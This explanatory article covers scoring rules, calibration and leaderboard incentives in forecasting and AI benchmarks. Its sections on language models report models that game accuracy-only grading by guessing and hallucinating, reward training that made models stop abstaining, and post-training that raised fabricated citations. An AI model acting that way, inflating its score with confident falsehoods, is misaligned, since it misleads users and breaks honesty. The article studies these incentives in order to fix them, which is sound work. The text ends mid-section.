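# How leaderboard metrics reward volume and overconfidence in forecasting contests and AI evaluation

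## What does a leaderboard metric reward?

A leaderboard is a public ranking of participants by a single number, and the metric is the rule that turns a participant's answers into that number. Metaculus, a platform where people put probabilities on future events, publishes leaderboards, as does Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. AI developers compare their language models on ranked benchmarks. On prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, participants are usually ranked by profit. People who care about their rank study the metric and adapt to it, and may end up doing something other than what the organiser hoped to measure. Gaming means raising one's score or rank without getting better at the task.

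Weather forecasters had this problem long before online contests existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described colleagues at the US Weather Bureau who could either ignore the official scoring system or base their forecasts on it, by "hedging" or "playing the system". He observed that it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to predict the weather. He doubted that scoring systems in general could completely avoid influencing forecasters badly, but he thought he had found an exception for forecasts stated as probabilities. Much of the theory of honest scoring grew out of that exception.

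### From an answer to a rank

A leaderboard's organiser scores each answer once the truth is known, combines the scores across questions, and attaches a reward to the total, such as a rank, a medal or money. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes how its tournaments do this. Each forecast gets a "Peer score", which compares its log score (explained below) with the log scores of everyone else on the same question. A participant's total is a weighted sum of their Peer scores, with zero for any question they skipped. Metaculus then divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each participant's total, and those with a negative total get nothing.

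Each step can distort behaviour even if the other two are sound. For scoring, Metaculus gives the example of a rule that rewards overconfidence even though it seems sensible. Under this rule, your score is the probability you gave to whatever happened. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80. The best forecast is 0%, which scores 0.83. The rule therefore rewards people for reporting certainty in whichever outcome they think is more likely.

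Problems in how a metric combines scores are harder to see. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the lifetime of a question. The question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only at the end. If the average stopped when a landing happened, an early Yes would put all the weight on the early days, and a forecaster could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the forecast later. This incentive would come from weights that depend on the answer, not from the score for any single day. Metaculus removes it by entering zeros for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close.

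A prize for first place alone can make a lucky score worth more than a good average score, even when nothing is wrong with the scores or the total.

### Scoring rules and the 60% forecaster

A scoring rule is a function that gives a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Write p for what the forecaster believes, q for what she reports, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between report and outcome:

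Brier score = (q − y)²

The modern Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier's original formula added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, such as both rain and no rain, so his scores for a question with two outcomes are twice the modern ones.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

log score = ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not

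Here higher is better and zero is perfect. Kaggle's log loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that both conventions are still used in the literature, which continues to cause confusion. It traces the log score to *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good (reprinted as Good, 1992). That paper began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society and suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates.

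A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write this as an inequality. Let S(q, p) be the expected score, higher being better, of someone who reports q and believes p. The rule is proper when S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for every p and q, and strictly proper when equality holds only at q = p. Waghmare and Ziegel call the journal version of this report, Gneiting and Raftery (2007), influential.

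That the Brier score is strictly proper takes three lines of calculus. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is q². So the expected penalty is

B(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Its derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). This is zero only at q = p, and since the second derivative is 2, a positive number, that point is the minimum. Rearranging B(q) gives something more useful still:

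B(q) = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the forecaster's own uncertainty, which she can't reduce by changing her report. The other term is the penalty for misreporting, the squared difference between the probability she reports and the one she believes.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the leaderboard ranks by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. It gives no credit for declining to answer and counts any report above 50% as a Yes. By her own estimate, she has a 60% chance of being marked correct whether she reports 51%, 60% or 100%. Under the other two metrics, these reports would get different scores.

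| Report | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 0.248 | −0.689 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | −0.673 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.400 | minus infinity |

Accuracy is a proper metric in the technical sense, because honest reporting never lowers a forecaster's expected score, but it is not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery classify it this way under the name "zero-one score". Participants ranked on accuracy have no reason to misreport which answer they think is likelier, but they can overstate or understate how much likelier it is without affecting their score. On a language-model benchmark, where a blank earns no more than an error, this disregard for confidence also makes a wild guess worth submitting.

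The table also shows that the Brier score barely penalizes small misreports. A forecaster who believes 60% but reports 51% worsens their expected score by only 0.008 a question. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between report and belief, so large misreports do much more damage to the score. Strict propriety guarantees that the honest report has the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how much better that score is. The size of this advantage matters when something else, such as a prize, rewards misreporting.

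Bessler (1989) and a co-author tested in a laboratory whether people find the misreport that an improper rule favours, after screening out subjects who did not value the money in proportion to its amount. Over many rounds the remaining subjects behaved as the theory predicts, though beginners sometimes missed the winning strategy in the early rounds. Participants in long-running contests also have many rounds in which to learn it. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone hopes to influence the forecaster. A developer who uses scores to choose between two versions of a model needs that consistency too.

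### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many proper rules, and each can be drawn as a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downward. The curve plots an honest forecaster's expected score, with higher being better, against her belief p. If she reports some other number q, her expected score is the height at p of the straight line that touches the curve at q. Because the curve is convex, that line never rises above it, so a misreport can never beat honesty. The gap between the line and the curve at p is the expected score she loses by misreporting. Conversely, any convex curve yields a proper rule, and the rule is strictly proper if the curve is bent everywhere. For accuracy, the curve is a V with its point at 50%. All reports on the same side of 50% share the same line, which is why 51% and 100% earned the same score.

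John McCarthy published a general form of this result in 1956. The statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage developed it in a 1971 paper on drawing out personal probabilities, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a simpler and more general version. Savage closed his paper with a long practical section, which Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, reproduces at length with a commentary in Japanese. Savage wrote that the question of which proper rule is best seemed important but had proved "surprisingly unproductive". An ideal respondent gives the same answers under every proper rule, so the only reason to prefer one is that real respondents fall short of the ideal.

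Those failings affect rankings. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can put imperfect forecasters in different orders, even with unlimited data. Suppose that 98 of 100 events happen, and that one forecaster said 99.9% for every event while another said 93%. Their average Brier scores are 0.020 and 0.022, so the bolder forecaster wins. Under the log score, their averages are −0.139 and −0.124, so the more cautious one wins. The order reverses because the log score heavily penalises the two misses at 99.9%. According to Metaculus, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 in log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. The platform only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so a single mistake cannot incur an infinite penalty. Because the mathematics does not determine how heavily to penalise confident errors, an organiser who picks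 a proper rule must still decide that.

### Calibration and information

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A forecaster is overconfident if those probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the forecaster's chance of being right justifies. When declining to answer is an option, overconfidence also includes answering when the chance of being right is too low for the stakes.

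Brier's paper has an early example of overconfidence. He grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they had said 60 to 79%, it rained 40% of the time. It also rained only 10% of the time when they had said 20 to 39%, so their error was partly a general tendency to overestimate the chance of rain. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

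A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she gives residents only the average rate of rain, which they could find in an almanac. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. He says 15% on the other 80 days, and it rains on 12. He is also perfectly calibrated, but only his forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella. His average Brier score is better too, at 0.12 compared with her 0.21.

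Statisticians call the missing quality sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. For yes-or-no questions, it is how close they come to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. They note that forecasts based on long-run averages, like the first forecaster's, are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. Sharpness alone doesn't show knowledge, since anybody can say 100%. But *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) shows that among calibrated forecasts, a better-informed one is on average at least as sharp as a less-informed one.

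A proper score combines calibration and knowledge into one number. This is convenient for a leaderboard but loses detail, because a middling score may come from a timid forecaster who is well calibrated or from a knowledgeable one who is overconfident. Measuring calibration separately helps with diagnosis. Calibration alone would be a poor ranking metric, because a forecaster who only repeats historical averages from an almanac would share first place.

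### What propriety assumes

The proof that honesty is best rests on two assumptions about the contest. One is that participants want the highest expected score. Savage saw several ways this could fail. Large payments make an expert think harder, but the reported numbers then reflect the expert's attitude to risk as well as beliefs. He hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would work better. A professional may also wish "to appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy" of promotion. A student competing for a single prize will try to maximise the chance of coming top, and the report that does this may not have the highest expected score. In the 60% example, someone who reports 100% on that one question will outscore the honest forecaster six times in ten.

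Savage also doubted that ordinary people would understand a rule stated in squares or logarithms, and he recommended tables and graphs. Participants who don't see that honesty improves their expected score have no particular reason to be honest.

The other assumption is that everyone answers the same set of questions. Gneiting and Raftery say that average scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. An honest forecaster who answers only questions where she is 95% sure has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. If she answers only questions where she is 60% sure, it is 0.24. A table of averages would rank her very differently in the two cases, even though she is equally honest and well calibrated in both. Ranking by totals instead rewards answering nothing when every answer adds a penalty, as with a running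 sum of Brier scores, and answering everything when a typical answer earns points.

One remedy is to compare each forecaster with a benchmark that faced the same questions. Meteorologists do this with skill scores, which express the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single question is 30%. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's, which is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. The same error therefore lowers the skill score more than five times as much when the event does not happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% maximizes their expected skill score by reporting about 22%.

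The advantage fades over many independent forecasts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973, because no single outcome then has much effect on the divisor. Metaculus similarly calls its tournament method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. Its Peer score has no divisor. It subtracts the other forecasters' average log score, which a participant's own report does not change, so the most honest report remains the best one on each question.

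## Why does grading by percentage correct reward guessing?

Grading by accuracy gives "I don't know" no more credit than an error, so a language model that is unsure of an answer can gain but not lose by guessing. In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this to explain why AI systems still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They argued that developers have ways to reduce hallucination, but the field's main tests give lower scores to models that admit uncertainty. Their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, added an experiment on four leading models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

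### Why a blank never beats the best guess

The argument rests on a short result called Observation 1. A question has a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions such as "I don't know". A binary grader gives every response either 0 or 1, with 0 for every abstention and 1 for at least one other response. The test-taker doesn't know which responses the grader will accept, but she has beliefs about it, represented as a probability distribution over possible graders. According to Observation 1, an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever she believes.

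For the proof, write g(r) for the grade that response r receives. An abstention gets 0 from every possible grader, so its expected score is 0. Every possible grader accepts at least one response, so the chances of acceptance, added up over the whole list, come to at least 1:

Σ Pr[g(r) = 1] ≥ 1

The probabilities that each response in a finite list is right add up to 1, so at least one response has a positive chance of being right. Its expected score equals that chance, which is higher than the score for abstaining.

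Guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is tiny. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. The proof makes no assumption about how a model works, so it also covers models that search the web, when the search doesn't settle the question.

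Accuracy did not penalise the 60% forecaster for exaggerating. It does more harm when participants can decline to answer, because it ranks those who admit ignorance below those who guess.

### A test of 100 questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly, as on a four-option multiple-choice test. If it guesses on all 40, it will get 10 right and 30 wrong on average. The table compares it with a model that knows just as much but abstains when unsure, and with a weaker model that knows only 50 answers and guesses the rest.

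| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Accuracy | Points with one off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 60, guesses 40 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Knows 60, leaves 40 blank | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |
| Knows 50, guesses 50 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 62.5% | 25 |

Accuracy ranks the abstaining model last, behind even the weaker model. A model that knew only 47 of the answers could expect to overtake it by guessing the other 53. The first model will almost certainly outscore it, because the chance that all 40 of the first model's guesses miss is about 1 in 100,000 if the guesses are independent. Deducting a point for each error reverses the order of the first two models, whose expected scores become 40 and 60, and leaves the weaker model well behind both.

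The first model gives its user 70 true answers and 30 false ones. If the answers all sound equally confident, the user can't tell which are false. The accuracy score includes the 10 lucky guesses but subtracts nothing for the 30 errors.

### How common this grading is

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks treat abstentions. They took the benchmarks from four leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. Two of these combined existing tests: the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models until 2025. The other two each covered a single benchmark. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks that require a model to fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions.

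Nine of the ten evaluations graded each task, or each part of a task, as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. SWE-bench gives a model the same mark for a faulty patch as for admitting it could not find a fix. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but its primary metric is accuracy.

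WildBench, the exception, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which makes bluffing even more attractive.

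Ten benchmarks are a small sample, since HELM alone contains hundreds of evaluations. In one of these, a test of social bias, the right answer to many questions is that nobody can know. The authors chose the tests that get the most attention, which is reasonable when the question is what developers compete on. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same pattern in four older benchmarks he describes as dominant: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. None of them rewards declining to answer. He also notes that a few newer leaderboards take abstention into account.

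### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions on which graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so its results show how much of a model's accuracy comes from guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's smaller models on it, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They asked the questions first as written, then with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess if unsure.

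| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. So o4-mini originally led because it was more willing to answer, rather than because it knew more. OpenAI had published a similar comparison from an earlier run, in which o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

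By these figures, about 43% of GPT-5-mini's answers were right when it could abstain, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered a further 62% of the questions, which raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. An accuracy leaderboard still rewards the developer for this change, because it counts only the correct answers.

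The same pattern appears when comparing models from different companies. Ravikumar reproduces older SimpleQA results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ranks above Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku by accuracy, with 8.6% of questions right compared with 5.1%. But GPT-4o-mini got 90.5% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku got 19.6% wrong and left the rest unanswered.

### An experiment with a consistency check

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer would lose rank by adding a simple safeguard against hallucination. In February 2026, they ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with default settings. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

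The safeguard had a model answer the question twice, independently. The same model then received both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know". The idea is that a model that knows a fact will tend to repeat it, while one that is making something up will tend to give a different answer the second time. For the comparison without the safeguard, the authors averaged the scores of the same two answers, so chance variation in the answers affected both conditions alike.

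The paper reports the share of correct answers and a net score, which is correct minus wrong. The error rates in the table were calculated by subtracting the net score from the share correct, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

| Model | Correct, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Correct when told to guess, without → with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
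| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

On the ordinary questions, the check reduced both errors and accuracy for every model. GPT-5's wrong answers fell by about 30 points and its correct answers by 7, but an accuracy leaderboard would show only the 7-point drop. If xAI alone had adopted the check, Grok 4 would have dropped from level with GPT-5 to just below Claude Opus 4.5. The company would also have paid for three model calls per question instead of one.

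The last column gives the results when the prompt stated the scoring. Kalai and colleagues call a question with such a prompt an open rubric. Here the prompt set the penalty for errors at zero and told the model never to abstain. The safeguard no longer reduced accuracy, and all four models scored one or two points higher with it than without it. These gains were small but statistically significant. The safeguard also improved all four models' scores when the prompt stated a penalty above zero.

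Abstaining was pointless in the zero-penalty test, so the test replaced the consistency check with a second prompt in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Choosing from two attempts would help on many tests, and a system that never abstains cannot lose points by abstaining. The result therefore doesn't change how much a cautious model loses on an ordinary leaderboard. It does suggest that a developer could build a system that declines by default and guesses on request, and that such a system would lose no points on a benchmark that asks for guesses.

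Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the request can affect a model's score. It declined to answer about a third of the plain questions and trailed GPT-5 by 12 points. When told to guess, it gained 9 points even without the safeguard, and the gap narrowed to 4. The authors warn that they did not design the experiment to compare models, and they did not adjust for cost. Even so, most of the 12-point gap seems to have come from how willing each model was to answer.

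### Where the errors come from

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for how hallucinations arise. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. They compare producing a valid statement with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice its error rate at sorting. The bound is useful when the model is calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays. A model can't reliably sort statements about facts that follow no pattern and that it has not seen. In a simplified setting, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates the minimum error rate.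 If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Pretraining pushes a model toward these errors even when the text contains none, and before anyone ranks the model. Accuracy grading explains why later training fails to remove them.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject that division of blame. They argue that hallucination is inherent in the transformer, the design behind current language models. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of words and has no representation of its own knowledge, so it cannot detect when it should abstain. Better incentives might change the style of its output but could not give it that ability. They cite their own experiments, in which an external fact-checker blocked every false answer by comparing the model's claims with a structured store of facts. Those experiments are good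 evidence that an external checker works, but weaker evidence that training cannot achieve part of the same effect.

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection by pointing out that a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. But that system isn't a transformer, so the example doesn't answer the later form of the objection. The SimpleQA figures are better evidence against it. If GPT-5-mini had no usable signal of which questions it would get wrong, it would decline at random, and the questions it declined would be about as easy for it as the ones it answered. Instead, it was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer and about 9% of the additional ones it answered when told to guess. Ackermann and Emanuilov might call this a learned pattern of words,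 but incentives can act on learned patterns. Their doubt that incentives could eliminate hallucination is better supported, because GPT-5-mini gave more wrong answers than right ones even when free to decline.

### Do models follow the reward?

Observation 1 shows that guessing raises the expected score. Whether this incentive explains how models behave is an empirical question. Because a leaderboard does not train a model, two things would have to be true: training that rewards accuracy produces guessing, and developers let accuracy rankings influence how they train models or which ones they release.

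Training experiments give fairly direct evidence that grading by percentage correct rewards guessing. Developers commonly refine a pretrained model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it towards responses that earn a higher reward. In *KARL* (2026), researchers trained models on short factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose, including on kinds of task outside the training set, but the models stopped abstaining entirely and hallucinated at high rates. *TruthRL* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. A right-or-wrong reward produced the highest accuracy, while a reward that distinguished abstentions from errors did best on truthfulness and kept accuracy competitive.

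Rewarding abstention has the opposite effect. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) took finished models such as Qwen3, which could already express uncertainty, and trained them further with a reward that gave an admission of uncertainty the same credit as a correct answer. Afterwards the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, while its accuracy fell by less than a relative 15%. A model could have earned full marks by declining every question, but this one stopped far short of that. The best strategy under a reward is therefore a better guide to the direction in which training changes a model than to the size of the change.

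A benchmark can also supply the training reward. Ravikumar discusses work by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with numerical answers and no tools involved, made models more likely to call software tools that they did not have. Ravikumar interprets this as a general habit of always producing an answer, which the training taught because declining to answer could not earn a reward. He also cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues, covering 20 datasets and two pairs of models, in which additional reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average.

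Commercial models are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely know what their training rewarded. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. That fits the theory, but the charts do not show which part of the later training caused the decline.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate a lack of knowledge from an incentive to make things up. He registered his predictions in advance and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models at different stages of training, and later to three more. Some questions had well-known sources, some had only obscure ones, and the rest had none. A model is unlikely to produce a correct citation whether the sources are obscure or don't exist,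 so a difference in its behaviour between those two cases would suggest something other than missing knowledge.

Invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining. Some of the measured rates are upper bounds, because the AI judge sometimes failed to find works that exist. Asking explicitly for citations also increased fabrication far more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated on the questions where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not, and adding the three extra models did not change that. He concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, since models that had simply learned to follow instructions might also supply citations on request. He says that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The three reinforcement-learning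 studies did this for short factual questions, and their results support the incentive account there, but they do not settle whether it also explains invented citations.

### Do developers follow the ranking?

The evidence about developers is weaker. Kalai and colleagues say, without citing evidence, that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including when they choose data, model designs and algorithms. OpenAI's blog post says that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers "to build models that guess rather than hold back". It also says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, which is consistent with the first claim if evaluations affect models through developers' decisions. Statements from people at a leading developer deserve some weight, but they also suit the developer, because they place part of the responsibility for its models' errors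 on tests that others wrote.

Companies care about these scores enough to publish them. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has reported results on mostly the same benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues also point out that Google's announcement of Gemini 3 used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, contrary to the intentions of the benchmark's creators. But advertising a score doesn't show that a company chose the model because of it. The strongest evidence would be internal records of a company rejecting a more cautious version of a model because it scored lower on accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues present none.

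Some companies have accepted lower accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, then used the comparison to argue for better metrics. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which declined to answer a third of the same questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through training aimed at honesty, without waiting for leaderboards to reward it. Ravikumar treats this progress as the main objection to his own view that benchmarks must change.

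He answers that this training works where a model recognises that it is unsure, and probably does much less where the model is wrongly confident. He presents the second claim as a conjecture. Errors below 10% from training alone, on a benchmark that tests abstention on questions known to be unanswerable, would count against it, and he would then no longer consider scoring reform necessary. The 24% deterioration he cites is evidence that training in reasoning can undo some of the gains from honesty training. It does not show that companies train models to reason because of leaderboards, since they would have plenty of commercial motives to do so anyway.

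Accuracy rankings therefore seem to be one pressure among several, and one that a company can resist if it values reliability enough to accept a lower rank. Resisting is easiest for a developer whose models already lead. A smaller company that needs a high rank to get noticed has more to lose from a safeguard like the consistency check, which removed two-thirds of Grok 4's errors but lowered its accuracy by 13 points.

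## Do penalties for wrong answers teach models when to abstain?

When wrong answers lose points, some guesses have a lower expected score than abstaining, which gives a model a reason to abstain that accuracy grading does not. To abstain on the right questions, the model also has to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct and abstain when that probability is below the threshold implied by the penalty. In experiments in 2026, many models abstained far more when a prompt offered them the option, but the size of the penalty had little effect on when they abstained.

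### The threshold a penalty sets

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to earn p − (1 − p)L by answering. This is more than zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold. A penalty of 1 sets it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Accuracy sets the penalty L to zero, so the threshold is also zero and every guess is worth making. Each guess in the earlier 100-question example had a 25% chance of being right, so it would lose half a point on average with a one-point penalty and break even with a penalty of a third of a point.

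Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this rule to Chow, whose 1970 work on classifiers showed that rejecting every case below a cost threshold is optimal. The same reasoning applies to a whole test. If a model answers a share k of the questions, a share r of those answers is right, and t is the threshold, its average score is

k(r − t) / (1 − t)

If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, a model outscores constant abstention only if enough of its answers are right. It needs more than 50% accuracy on the questions it answers when each wrong answer loses one point, and more than 75% when each loses three. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 56 right is 70% accurate, so it scores 32 points with the smaller penalty and −16 with the larger one.

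A single penalty tests only whether the model's confidence is on the correct side of one threshold. At L = 1, a model that is 51% sure and a model that is 99% sure should both answer, and they earn the same score if they are right. Proper scoring rules test every threshold at once. To see how, rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, which leaves the threshold where it was. Someone who reports a probability q of being right would answer at every threshold below q. Write y = 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and add up the scores over all those thresholds:

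∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2 = y/2 − (q − y)²/2

The last term is half the Brier score with its sign reversed, and y/2 does not depend on the reported probability. The Brier score is therefore an equal mixture of threshold scores, one for every possible penalty. Moon credits Schervish (1989) and Ehm and colleagues (2016) with the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores. The log score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, which is why it penalized the two misses at 99.9% so heavily.

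### A benchmark that subtracts errors

The best-known test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models. A software agent generated its original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without search tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

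A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, for example, "25" counts as partly correct. The headline number is a net score:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero. A wrong answer loses 1 point, so the threshold for answering is 50% confidence. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the instruction to be confident doesn't give a number.

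At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The table shows four of the 36. The net scores for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku are approximate because they were calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 |
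| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | −10 |

GPT-5 tied for first on accuracy but fell below a much less knowledgeable model once errors counted against it. A model that declined every question would have come fourth under this scoring. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The penalty didn't prevent a model that guessed freely from winning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place later that month with a hallucination rate of 88%, a figure that VentureBeat also reported. At that rate, a model reaches a net score of zero with only 47% accuracy, and further right answers can then lift it above models that abstain more but answer fewer questions correctly. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to leading accuracy rather than a low hallucination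 rate.

The best scores have since risen quickly. In Artificial Analysis' ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 by September. The company then released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

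Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that list, at 68%, so its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon ranks first on net score despite its much lower accuracy because it made about a quarter as many errors as Fable 5.1.

### How to get a low hallucination rate

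Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

An 88% rate means that, of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it answered 88% wrongly and gave a partial answer or declined on the rest. It does not mean that 88% of all the model's answers are false.

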